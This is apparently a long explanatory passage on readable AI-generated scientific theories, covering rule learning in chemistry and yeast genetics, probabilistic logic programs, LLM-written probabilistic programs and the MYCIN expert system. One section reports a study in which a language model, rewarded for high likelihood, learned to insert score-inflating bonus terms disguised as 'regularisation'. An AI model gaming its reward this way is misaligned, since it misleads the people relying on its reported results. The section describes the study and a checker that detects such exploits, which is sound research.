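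A reader soon sees that p1 means "parent", but a relation defined by five other invented relations would be much harder to understand. In Cropper and Morel's comparison of five systems, only Metagol invents relations automatically. Two others can do it if the user specifies the number and types of the new relation's arguments, and the 2020 version of Popper can't do it at all.

### Rules about drugs and mutations

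Much of the early scientific work was in chemistry. King, Muggleton and colleagues (1992), in *Drug design by machine learning*, gave a system called Golem data on 44 variants of the antibiotic trimethoprim and tested its rules on 11 others. The examples were comparisons, such as "drug 20 is more active than drug 15". In Cropper and Dumančić's translation, one learned rule says that drug A is more active than drug B if two sets of conditions hold. B must have nothing attached at positions 4 and 5, and a group with flexibility above 6 at position 3. A's group at position 3 must be less flexible than B's, have polarisability 1 and not be a hydrogen donor. A chemist can check each condition against what is known about how the drug binds, though a layperson would struggle.

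A larger test concerned mutagenicity, the tendency of a substance to cause genetic mutations. King, Muggleton and colleagues (1996) presented the method to a scientific readership in *Structure-activity relationships derived by machine learning*, and the same four researchers compared it with other methods in *Theories for mutagenicity* (Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues, 1996). They used 230 nitroaromatic compounds, which occur in car exhaust and in industrial synthesis. Of these, 138 were active, meaning they had a positive mutagenicity score, and 92 were not.

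Chemists had already fitted a linear regression to 188 of the compounds and set aside the other 42, for which regression worked badly. Two of the regression's four attributes were physical quantities, the compound's hydrophobicity and the energy of one of its electron orbitals. The chemists had devised the other two for this dataset, an indicator for compounds with three or more fused rings and another for five exceptional compounds called acenthrylenes.

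Progol received the two physical quantities but not the indicators. Instead it received 12,203 facts about atoms and bonds, for example that a certain atom in a certain compound is an aromatic carbon with a partial charge of 0.067. In a second version, Srinivasan and colleagues added definitions of general chemical concepts, such as a benzene ring or a nitro group. They measured accuracy on compounds left out of the training data:

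| Method | 188 compounds | 42 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, four attributes | 89% | 67% |
| Neural network, four attributes | 89% | 69% |
| Decision tree, four attributes | 88% | 83% |
| Progol, atoms and bonds | 82% | 83% |
| Progol, atoms, bonds and chemical concepts | 88% | 83% |
| Always guessing the more common class | 66% | 69% |

Srinivasan and colleagues had conjectured that ILP would significantly outperform methods restricted to ready-made attributes. It didn't, so they claimed only that it performs comparably. On the 42 difficult compounds, Progol beat regression and the neural network but only equalled the decision tree, which classifies by a series of questions about attributes and is also fairly readable. Progol's advantage was that it didn't need the two expert indicators. Without them, the accuracy of the other three methods fell to between 82% and 86% on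 the larger set.

The theory for the 42 compounds is a single rule, that a compound is active if it contains a five-membered aromatic ring with a conjugated double bond. Domain experts judged this structure a new warning sign for mutagenicity, according to the Imperial College Computational Bioinformatics Laboratory. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the double bond stabilises the ring, giving the molecule more time to reach its target. This mechanism is not part of the rule, which they tested only on compounds whose activity chemists had already measured. Progol also put the five exceptional acenthrylenes, whose low activity had puzzled the chemists, into a general class defined by a limit on the orbital energy and the presence of a five-membered ring.

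### Robot Scientists

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a reasoning program connected to a laboratory robot to test new hypotheses. The system worked on yeast strains that each lacked one gene, and had to infer what the missing gene does from how the strain grew. The biology was already known, so the researchers could check the answers. The system chose experiments to eliminate wrong hypotheses cheaply, which cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

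Its successor, Adam, looked for something new. Biologists believed that certain enzymes exist in yeast but didn't know which genes encode them. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, gave Adam a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites. Its hypotheses were single facts, of the form "this gene encodes that enzyme". The search for the enzyme 2-aminoadipate transaminase went as follows:

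1. The program found in a database that a gene in the brown rat encodes this enzyme.
2. It searched the yeast genome for similar sequences and found three genes, YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W. This gave three hypotheses.
3. From the metabolic model, it worked out which available chemicals are close to the enzyme's reaction. If a gene encodes the enzyme, adding such a chemical should affect a strain without that gene differently from normal yeast.
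4. The robot grew both kinds of yeast with and without each chemical, 24 times for each combination, and a statistical program judged whether the responses differed.

In step 2, the team generated hypotheses with standard tools for comparing sequences, not by learning rules. The earlier robot had generated hypotheses by logic alone, but the paper's *Supporting Online Material* reports that this was "too inefficient" for a model of this size. In the new system, logic represented the knowledge and helped to plan the experiments.

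Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The researchers then searched the literature and found the following:

| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| New, with statistically significant support from the growth experiments | 12 |
| Strong evidence already in the literature | 6 |
| Probably wrong | 1 |
| New, without significant support | 1 |

Growth is indirect evidence, so the researchers purified the proteins of the three transaminase genes and measured their activity by hand. All three were active, although the result for YER152C is only probable according to the supporting material. A database had already listed YGL202W, so the direct measurements confirmed two of the 12 new hypotheses. The other ten rest on differences in growth. Two years later, King wrote in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that, as far as he knew, nobody outside his group had tried to reproduce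 the results.

One of Adam's best-supported hypotheses, that the gene BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase, was probably wrong. All 11 chemicals tested had the predicted effect, but other work shows that the gene helps to regulate enzymes, which may be enough to explain the growth differences. Adam's metabolic model did not include regulation, so the program could not consider this explanation. Anyone could read the hypothesis and the model, but only a biologist with knowledge from outside the model could notice what was missing.

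Adam also recorded its whole investigation in logic, in a 366-megabyte record of more than 10,000 units of research nested ten levels deep. Every line has a precise meaning, but according to the supporting material the record is for computers to analyse, and King, Rowland and colleagues describe their paper as its "human-friendly summary". A person auditing the work would still need software to find the relevant part.

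### Where rule learners get stuck

The search becomes large very quickly. Cropper and Morel give a formula for its maximum size. For one relation to be learned, and with two arguments in every relation, the number of possible rules is

*R* = *v*² × [C(*bv*², 1) + C(*bv*², 2) + … + C(*bv*², *m*)]

Here *b* is the number of relations allowed in the body, *v* the number of variables, and *m* the maximum number of conditions. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are *R* + C(*R*, 2) possible theories with at most two rules. For grandparents, with one relation, three variables and two conditions, *R* is 9 × (9 + 36) = 405, which gives 82,215 theories. With five relations, four variables and three conditions, there are about 930 billion. Many of these theories differ only in the names of their variables, so these counts are upper limits on the number of distinct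 theories.

Pruning helps a great deal. In the smaller space, one failed test eliminates all 404 two-rule theories that contain the over-general rule from the table. Even so, a learner can't search every theory a scientist might think of, so users have to set strict limits. In the mutagenicity study, a rule could contain at most four literals, the basic parts of a rule.

People also have to supply the vocabulary. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote definitions of general chemical concepts by hand, which raised Progol's accuracy on the 188 compounds from 82% to 88%. They argue that this is a modest requirement, because the concepts are elementary and apply throughout chemistry, unlike indicators designed for one dataset. In a field without established concepts, however, nobody would know what to define. Predicate invention might help, but it would have to build new concepts from the relations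 the user supplied.

Errors in the data cause a different problem, since strict entailment lets one bad example refute a correct rule. Suppose somebody mistakenly lists "Ada is a grandparent of Cleo" as a negative example. The correct rule now fails, but this one passes:

grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y), parent(W,X)

According to this rule, people can be grandparents only if their own parents are on record. Ben qualifies because the data include Ada, and Ada doesn't because nobody entered her parents. The rule is readable and fits every example. A reader would reject it at once only because everyone knows what a grandparent is. If the rule were about an unfamiliar molecule, a reader could mistake the same kind of error for a discovery.

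The 2020 version of Popper can't handle such errors. Progol's settings in the mutagenicity study allowed each rule to cover up to five inactive compounds, and other learners weigh errors against the length of the theory. With this tolerance, a single counterexample no longer refutes a rule, so pruning is less reliable.

Finally, measurements must be converted into facts before a rule learner can use them. In the mutagenicity study, the researchers entered each molecule into a modelling program, which assigned atom types and calculated charges, as Imperial College's *Predicting mutagenicity* explains. Adam observed only how much light passed through yeast cultures, and its software needed statistics to judge from 6.6 million measurements whether two strains grew differently. Each step can introduce errors that the rule learner then treats as facts.

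### Adding neural networks and language models

Recent work uses neural networks for the parts that rule learners do badly. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) combines ILP with multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Such a model could in principle look at a photograph of a windowsill and supply the fact that a fern stands in direct sun. The rules learned from such facts would be just as readable, and a program could still check that they fit the facts. But if the model mistook a bright lamp for the sun, the error would affect every later step, and someone would have to compare the facts with the photographs to find it.

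A network can also replace the search. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes a model that can induce rules in a new domain without retraining. Each example lists which conditions are true and which are false. The network works from statistics rather than from weights for particular relations such as "parent". Its numerical output then becomes a discrete rule in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives that each combine several conditions. For example, a fern might wilt if it stands in direct sun and has dry soil, or if it stands in a draught. The aim is a rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

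A person can read such a rule and test it on the examples without trusting the network, so the network's opacity does little to weaken that check. But when a network goes straight to a rule, there is no record of why it passed over the alternatives, whereas Popper's search can be traced to see why each theory was eliminated. Losing that record is serious if another rule fits the examples equally well and predicts harm.

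Language models can also translate the learned rules into ordinary prose, as Ai and colleagues did in 2025. These translations need checking, because a fluent paraphrase can leave out a condition. A reader who relies on the prose alone would then be evaluating a slightly different theory from the one the program uses.

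## How can readable theories express uncertainty?

A single exception refutes a strict logical rule, as with the fern rule, and almost every useful rule outside mathematics has exceptions. Progol let each rule get a few examples wrong, but this tolerance was a setting of the learner and not part of the theory, so a reader could not tell how often to expect a rule to fail. A scientist AI needs this uncertainty written into its theories.

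Uncertainty can lie inside a theory or between theories. Suppose a woman owns a cheap burglar alarm that goes off in 80% of burglaries and misses the rest at random. She may know this theory to be exactly right and still not know whether the alarm will sound next time. Her neighbour has an alarm that either works every time or is disconnected, and he gives 0.8 to the theory that it works. Both expect their alarm to sound in the next burglary with probability 0.8, but a burglary teaches them different things:

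| Probability that the alarm sounds next time | Before any burglary | After it has sounded once | After it has stayed silent once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable alarm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Untested alarm | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

Evidence can settle the neighbour's question but not the owner's. A bare "0.8" doesn't show this difference, which affects what each should do. The neighbour should test his alarm, and the owner should buy a better one.

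### Logic programs with probabilities

ProbLog, an extension of logic programming, keeps the rules strict and attaches probabilities to facts. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, explain it with an example about an alarm, which in a shortened form has four lines:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
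alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

The symbol ":-" is the arrow of a logical rule, so either event sets off the alarm. The first two lines give the probability of each event. The meaning of the whole comes from the distribution semantics, which Taisuke Sato published in 1995 and which ProbLog shares with languages such as PRISM and ICL, according to *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013). Each probabilistic fact works like an independent toss of a weighted coin, which either puts the fact into the program or leaves it out. After all the tosses, an ordinary logic program remains, and the alarm either follows from it or doesn't. The probability of a statement is the probability that it is provable in a program sampled this way, as *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) defines it. Two facts allow four outcomes:

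| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| no | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | no |

The rows with an alarm add up to P(alarm) = 0.28, which is 1 minus the probability of the only row without one (0.9 × 0.8). A burglary occurs in rows with a total probability of 0.10, so if the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary is 0.10 / 0.28, or about 0.36. If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the rows with an earthquake remain, and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. No rule links burglaries to earthquakes, but the earthquake already explains the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary.

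We can express a rule that usually holds by adding a condition that is usually true. In the full example, a neighbour calls if the alarm sounds and the neighbour hears it, and each neighbour hears it with probability 0.7. The exception now has a name, so a reader can question it. Added conditions also separate the two kinds of uncertainty. An unreliable alarm needs a new probabilistic fact for each night, such as works(monday), while an untested alarm needs a single fact, connected, that applies to every night.

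Fierens and colleagues also compute the most probable complete explanation for a call from one neighbour, John. It includes an earthquake, no burglary, and two neighbours who both heard the alarm. Given the call, this explanation has a probability of 0.45, but a burglary has a probability of 0.36. A system that reported only its best explanation would leave out the possibility of a burglary. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this mistake by averaging over explanations.

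The program relies on two assumptions that aren't written in it. One is that the probabilistic facts are independent, which is wrong if burglars take advantage of earthquakes. The other is that nothing else can set off the alarm, since ProbLog treats whatever it cannot derive as false. The program therefore gives zero probability to a cat setting off the alarm on a night without a burglary or an earthquake. Either assumption is easy to correct by adding a rule or fact, but only a reader who knows ProbLog would notice it.

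The probabilities can be learned from data instead of set by a person. Fierens and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this when some facts are unobserved. It alternates between estimating how probable those facts are and adjusting the theory's probabilities to match. The rules can also be learned, with methods like those in the previous section.

### Weights that are not probabilities

Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos developed, attaches numbers to the rules themselves. Each exception makes a possible world less probable instead of ruling it out. The probability of a world *x* is

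P(*x*) = exp(*w*₁*n*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*n*₂(*x*) + …) / *Z*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of rule *i*, *nᵢ*(*x*) is the number of cases in which the rule holds in that world, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rules can contradict each other, and the weights then determine the balance between them.

The drawback is that nobody can read a weight by itself. Start with the single statement "there is a burglary" and give it a weight of −2.2. Since exp(−2.2) is about 1/9, the odds of a burglary are one to nine, and its probability is 0.1. Now add the rule "if there is a burglary, the alarm sounds" with a weight of 1.39, which makes every world that satisfies it four times as heavy:

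| World | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| Burglary, alarm | 1/9 × 4 = 4/9 |
| Burglary, no alarm | 1/9 |
| No burglary, alarm | 4 |
| No burglary, no alarm | 4 |

Given a burglary, the alarm sounds with probability 0.8, as the author may have intended. But the probability of a burglary has dropped from 0.1 to 5/77, about 0.065, because a world without a burglary can't violate the new rule. The alarm also sounds on half of all nights without a burglary, because no rule makes it less likely. In ProbLog, the 0.1 beside "burglary" remains the probability of a burglary before any evidence, whatever rules are added. In Markov logic, changing one rule can change the meaning of every other number, so a reader has to consider the whole theory or use a program to compute what it implies.

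Fierens and colleagues point out that ProbLog can define a relation by recursion, as the two rules for "ancestor" did, but Markov logic in general cannot. Over a fixed, finite set of individuals, though, every ProbLog program has an equivalent Markov logic network. *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026) describes a language that puts weights on logic-programming rules and includes ProbLog as a special case. It gives authors more freedom, but readers face the same difficulty where authors use general weights.

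### Theories written as programs

Logical rules are awkward for theories about growth rates, doses or temperatures. Such theories can instead be written as probabilistic programs, which contain random choices and so define a probability distribution over their outcomes. In 2008, Noah Goodman and colleagues introduced Church, an influential language for writing these programs. Widely used successors include Stan, PyMC and NumPyro.

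Suppose a gardener finds a packet of seeds and doesn't know whether they are fresh or old. Here is a theory of the packet, in simplified code:

```
fresh = flip(0.5)
rate = 0.9 if fresh else 0.3
sprouts = number of successes in 3 tries of flip(rate)
observe(sprouts == 2)
return fresh
```

The first three lines describe how the data arise. The packet is fresh with probability 0.5, fresh seeds sprout 90% of the time and old ones 30%, and the gardener plants three. The fourth line conditions the program on the observation that two seeds sprouted. The simplest way to do this is to run the first three lines many times and discard every run that doesn't produce exactly two sprouts. Of 1,000 runs, about 500 have fresh seeds, and about 122 of those produce two sprouts, as do about 95 of the runs with old seeds. Roughly 56% of the remaining runs have fresh seeds, so the posterior probability that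 the packet is fresh is about 0.56. The next seed should sprout with probability 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.3, or about 0.64.

The program contains both kinds of uncertainty. The first line is for uncertainty about which of two theories of the packet is right, and the third is for the chance within each theory. A gardener who can read code can dispute the 0.3, or point out that a packet might be half fresh, then edit one line and run the program again.

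A program can also contain loops, equations or a simulation of a whole organ, so it can express theories from very different sciences. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, note that physicists write differential equations while medical researchers draw causal diagrams, and that other researchers have proposed probabilistic programs as a common language for these fields. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also recommends such programs for automated science, because a machine could revise a hypothesis as code, compute how well it fits, and simulate the effects of an intervention. But some of these programs are hundreds of lines long, and a reader must understand how the lines interact as well as what each one means.

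### The cost of an exact answer

Two probabilistic facts gave four cases. Thirty give more than a billion, since each additional fact doubles the number, and *Beyond the Grounding Bottleneck* (2019) describes listing them all as infeasible. ProbLog systems therefore turn the program into a logical formula and compute its weighted model count:

WMC(*φ*) = Σ over the worlds *M* that satisfy *φ* of Π over the literals *l* in *M* of *w*(*l*)

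In *smProbLog* (2023), a probabilistic fact has weight *p* if it is true and 1 − *p* if it is false, and derived statements such as "alarm" have weight 1. For the formula "the alarm sounds, and it sounds exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake", the weights of the cases that make it true add up to 0.28. Programs can reduce the work by exploiting the formula's structure, much as calculating 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 avoids adding up three cases. They can also leave out anything irrelevant to the question. For example, if John calls and nothing is known about Mary, the other neighbour, Fierens and colleagues remove her from the calculation, which leaves eight cases instead of sixteen.

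These methods can handle large programs with a favourable structure, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. With continuous quantities such as doses, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no formula. Most systems for probabilistic programs therefore compute approximate answers.

The gardener's method of discarding runs that don't match is the easiest to understand and often the slowest. If she planted 30 seeds and 20 sprouted, only about one run in 5,000 would match. Faster samplers move step by step between nearby settings of the hidden quantities, favouring settings that fit the data. They can miss an isolated group of good settings without any sign of it in the output. Other methods compute a bound on the answer or train a neural network to estimate it.

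An approximation leaves the theory just as readable but makes it harder to check that the answer follows from the theory. Anyone can confirm the 0.28 by hand. For a sampled answer, a reader can check every line of the program but still has to trust that the sampler computed what those lines imply. Sampling error is partly predictable, because quadrupling the number of independent samples halves the typical error. A bound or a trained network may be off by an unknown amount. Readers can rerun the program with a different method, or try the method on a small program whose exact answer they know, but neither check covers every question.

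Rare events are the hardest to estimate by simulation, and a safety guardrail has to estimate them. If an action causes harm with probability 0.001, a set of 1,000 independent simulations will show no harm more than a third of the time. Distinguishing a probability of 0.001 from 0.002 would take far more simulations or a method designed for rare events.

### Language models as authors of programs

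Until recently, a person with training in statistics had to write these programs. In Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), *From Word Models to World Models*, a language model does part of this work by translating English into code. The example starts with an existing world model, a Church program about a tug-of-war tournament. The program gives each player a hidden strength, drawn from a bell curve around 50, and a hidden degree of laziness between 0 and 1. Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on code, turns statements into conditions and questions into queries. Given that Josh had beaten Lio, Alex and then both of them together, the system simulated 1,000 tournaments consistent with these results and estimated that a newcomer, Gabe, had a 23.9% chance of beating Josh. With 1,000 samples, a repeat could easily give 22% or 26%, so the decimal means little.

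The translation makes vague words exact. Codex turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60 and "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9. These thresholds are arbitrary, but a reader can find and change them in the code. The translation also loses some meaning. The sentence about Lio and Alex began "Even working as a team", which suggests that they cooperated well, but nothing in the code reflects this. Wong and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and chose the least efficient form of inference for its simplicity, so the examples don't show how reliable such translations would be at scale.

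In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) let the model write the theory too. GPT-4V proposes programs, the PyMC system fits them to the data, and a language model criticises the results before the next round. They tested the system on six series of data, such as beer sales and airline passengers. It forecast more accurately than the Automatic Statistician, an older program with a vocabulary designed by experts, on three series, less accurately on two and equally well on one. An opaque neural network did better than the new system on four of the six, and on beer sales its error was 0.02 against 0.22. On airline passengers the network did worse, with an error of 0.22. A variant of the new system had an error of 0.08 on that series, and its theory can easily be described as a repeating cycle whose swings grow over time.

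Li and colleagues look for one best program, which leaves out the uncertainty between theories. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, includes it by treating the language model as a source of prior probabilities. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, the model writes many programs, and the answer is a weighted average:

P(answer | data, description) = Σ P(program | data, description) × P(answer | data, program)

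P(program | data, description) ∝ P(program | description) × P(data | program)

The uncertainty inside each theory is in the last factor of the first line, and the uncertainty between theories is in the weights. Companies often don't release the probability that their model writes a given program, so Domke samples programs, which makes the likelier ones appear more often, and weights each by an estimate of how probable it makes the data. He invented new problems, since the model might have memorised standard ones, and compared the result with a plain average over the programs:

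| Problem | Programs written | Programs that ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | 1,024 | 960 | 0.793, against 0.573 for the plain average |
| How biased is a coin? | 1,024 for each of three descriptions | 848 to 989 | Answers reflect the different descriptions |
| A candidate's popularity | 1,024 | 568 | Little obvious benefit |
| Temperatures in several cities | 1,024 | 736 | Not obviously better |
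| Gold in a rod, 30 tests | 16,384 | 192 | Sensible |
| Gold in a rod, 150 tests | 16,384 | 71 | Clearly better than the plain average |

In the rain problem, it had rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three. Many programs treated the days as independent and predicted about 0.36. One program that allowed for wet spells fitted the record much better and dominated the average. A reader can inspect that program and see why the forecast is high. The prior is harder to inspect, because it depends on which programs a language model tends to write. Domke shows that the method needs many more samples if the model rarely writes the programs that fit best. If it never writes them, those hypotheses are missing and the omission goes undetected, which is the problem that worried Bengio.

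A model may write the same theory in several ways. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) approximates the posterior with weighted programs from a language model. It groups programs that behave identically on the inputs of interest, to compare theories regardless of wording.

The problem is more serious if every candidate is wrong. Suppose the gardener plants 60 seeds and 40 sprout. Neither a rate of 0.9 nor 0.3 fits, but the program assigns a probability of 0.993 to the seeds being fresh and predicts that the next one will sprout with probability 0.90, although only two in three have done so. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other, so the least bad one ends up with nearly all the probability as data accumulate.

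In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Domke's method to predict losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires in American counties. For each hazard, a language model wrote 250 programs, and after data from 20 counties a single program held between 0.998 and 1.000 of the weight. They then chose new weights by how well the mixture predicted each county when that county was left out of the data, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. This spread the weight over two or three programs, and the forecasts for ten new counties were about as accurate as before. For hurricanes, the program that had held nearly all the weight received almost none. Someone who had read only that program would have mistaken one of several equally predictive theories for an established result. The new weights express more uncertainty,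 but they are no longer probabilities that a theory is true, and Bhide and colleagues don't claim that the weights measure the real uncertainty.

### Weighted theories of a kidney and a neuron

In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to scientific simulators. Their system, ModelSMC, keeps a population of programs, has a language model revise them, then copies those that fit well and drops those that don't. In one test, they took a simulator of how the kidney regulates potassium and replaced its model of the hormone aldosterone with a constant. The data were sparse, with measurements at five times for each of four diets. In every run, the system gave most of the weight to a narrow family of mechanisms close to the one they had removed. That mechanism was already in the scientific literature, so the test is better evidence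 that the system can recover known mechanisms than that it can discover new ones.

In another test, ModelSMC extended a standard simulator of a neuron to fit real recordings. Programs that added a slow potassium current ranked first in nine of ten runs, but the data did not determine which other current, if any, should be added with it. Reporting only the best program would have hidden this uncertainty. The weighted population of programs did not improve accuracy. A simplified version that kept only one program at a time had a better median fit on all three tasks that Wahl and colleagues measured, though they regard the results as comparable.

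They also acknowledge that the weights may be biased. The simulators are too complicated for an exact likelihood, so a pretrained neural network estimates it from simulated data, but their proof that the method converges assumes exact likelihoods. The ten neuron runs produced 1,445 programs, which a language model sorted into types before anyone compared the weights. The conclusion about the potassium current is easy to read, but to verify it a person would have to check the programs, the sorting and the estimated likelihoods. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) estimates its likelihoods by sampling from the program itself, so the reader has one fewer network to trust.

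### Programs that inflate their own scores

All these systems rank theories by the probability that a program assigns to the data, and a program can get that number wrong. A valid theory's probabilities for all possible results add up to 1. For one coin toss, it might give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails. Languages such as PyMC also let an author add an arbitrary bonus to the logarithm of the probability, which has legitimate uses in statistics. A bonus of 3 multiplies both probabilities by about 20, so heads and tails each get a "probability" of 10. The program then seems to explain any result far better than a theory without the bonus, though its predictions are no better.

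Karwowski and colleagues trained a small language model by trial and error to write PyMC programs for three yes-or-no observations, and rewarded it for a high reported likelihood. The instructions listed the bonus among the permitted constructs. There were only eight possible datasets, so the researchers could check whether their probabilities summed to 1. Invalid programs appeared by the fifth training step in both runs, and the highest scores were impossible for any real probability. The bonus appeared in 4.6% of the valid programs in one run and 3.6% in the other, while fewer than 1% of programs from untrained models contained any such exploit. Some of the added lines had names such as "regularisation", a legitimate statistical technique, so someone skimming the code could easily have accepted them.

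A mechanical check works better here than careful reading. Karwowski and colleagues define a restricted language in which a program must use each data point exactly once, cannot add bonuses, and cannot add two distributions together as if the sum were itself a distribution. They prove that the probabilities in every such program add up to 1. Their checker for PyMC rejected all 20 exploits they had collected from the highest-scoring programs, but it can't be guaranteed to catch every exploit, because Python code can alter itself as it runs. A checker for Stan can offer stronger guarantees because that language is more restrictive.

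The restriction excludes some honest theories. Of 1,163 published Stan models, 62% fit the safe version unchanged or with mechanical edits, and Karwowski and colleagues project 79.5% if the language gains a built-in way to write mixtures and modelers replace priors that don't add up to 1. Scientists would have to rewrite the other models more thoroughly or leave them out. The guarantee covers only the arithmetic of the score, so a program that passes can still be a bad theory or fail through a numerical error when run.

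## What did expert systems and Cyc show about writing knowledge down as rules?

Most of the readable theories so far would fit on a few pages. Expert systems and Cyc were far larger, and people wrote nearly all of their contents by hand. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists to a narrow problem, such as choosing an antibiotic. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 with the much wider aim of writing down common sense. Expert systems and Cyc are the largest trials so far of readable models of the world, or parts of it, and many of their problems appeared only as they grew.

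### MYCIN and its certainty factors

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on which drugs to give for a serious infection, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It covered infections of the blood first and meningitis later. In English, one of its rules reads roughly as follows:

> If the infection is a primary bacteremia, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

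To test a conclusion, the program looked for rules that could establish it, then tried to establish those rules' conditions from other rules or by asking the doctor. The doctor could ask why the program needed a certain fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules involved. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

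The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) with which an expert rates how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Doctors could also qualify their own answers when they weren't sure, as the instructions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* explain. MYCIN multiplied the factor of a rule by the certainty of its least certain condition. If the doctor was sure of the first two conditions above but gave the gut only 0.8, the rule supported *Bacteroides* with 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. When a second rule supported the same organism, the program combined the two positive factors *x* and *y* as

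*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

A second factor of 0.4 would therefore raise the total to 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74.

The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it assumes that the rules draw on separate evidence, and this assumption isn't written in any of them. The formula is the same as the one for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. If two rules with a factor of 0.7 both depend on the same laboratory result, the total is still 0.91, although there is only one piece of evidence. The scheme also has no separate prior, so the expert has to allow for how common an organism is when choosing each factor.

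### The blinded evaluation

An earlier test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret, because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed a stricter test for meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases from a county hospital. Five Stanford specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident, a medical student and MYCIN each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. For each case, the researchers put these nine prescriptions and the treatment the patient had actually received into random order and a standard format. They sent them to eight specialists at other institutions, who did not know that one of the prescribers was a program.

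| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases accepted by most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
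| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and all 80 came from the same ten cases, so it is safer to conclude that it prescribed about as well as specialists for difficult meningitis. In one of the three cases where it did not win approval from a majority of the eight evaluators, it prescribed penicillin, which four of them had also chosen. Yu and colleagues credit MYCIN's detailed rules and its thoroughness, since it never left out a rare disease that somebody had entered. They did not settle whether practising physicians would accept it.

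### Rules without their reasons

The evaluators rated prescriptions without seeing the rules, so the study can't show whether anybody could learn medicine from the rules. William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, found that even he could not always understand them. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls an essay he wrote that April about why the "tetracycline rule" was so difficult. The rule keeps the program from giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. It is short and clear but omits the reason, which is that the drug permanently discolours growing teeth. Someone who doesn't know the reason can't tell when to break the rule, for example when a child is dying, no other drug will work, and a doctor might accept stained teeth.

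Clancey later built GUIDON, a program to teach students from MYCIN's rules. He expected this to be straightforward because MYCIN could already display its reasoning, but the displays helped students very little. In a 1983 paper, he traced the difficulty to knowledge that the rule writers had used but left out of the rules. Some of it was causal, as with tetracycline. Another rule recommends combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second type of drug, but omits the fact that the two work better together against a certain dangerous infection. Other missing knowledge was about method. One rule checks that the patient is an adult before it considers alcoholism, so that the program won't ask whether a small child drinks, but the written rule presents age and alcoholism as the same kind of condition.

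*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that programs reasoning from basic principles take very small steps, which made them too slow for large practical problems on the computers of the time. Most expert systems therefore stored experts' ready-made tactics without the reasons behind them. By 1993 Clancey regarded explanations for rules as after-the-fact accounts of a design. In his view, they help people work out why somebody wrote a rule and improve it later, but they don't prove that the rule is correct.

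### XCON and the cost of keeping rules true

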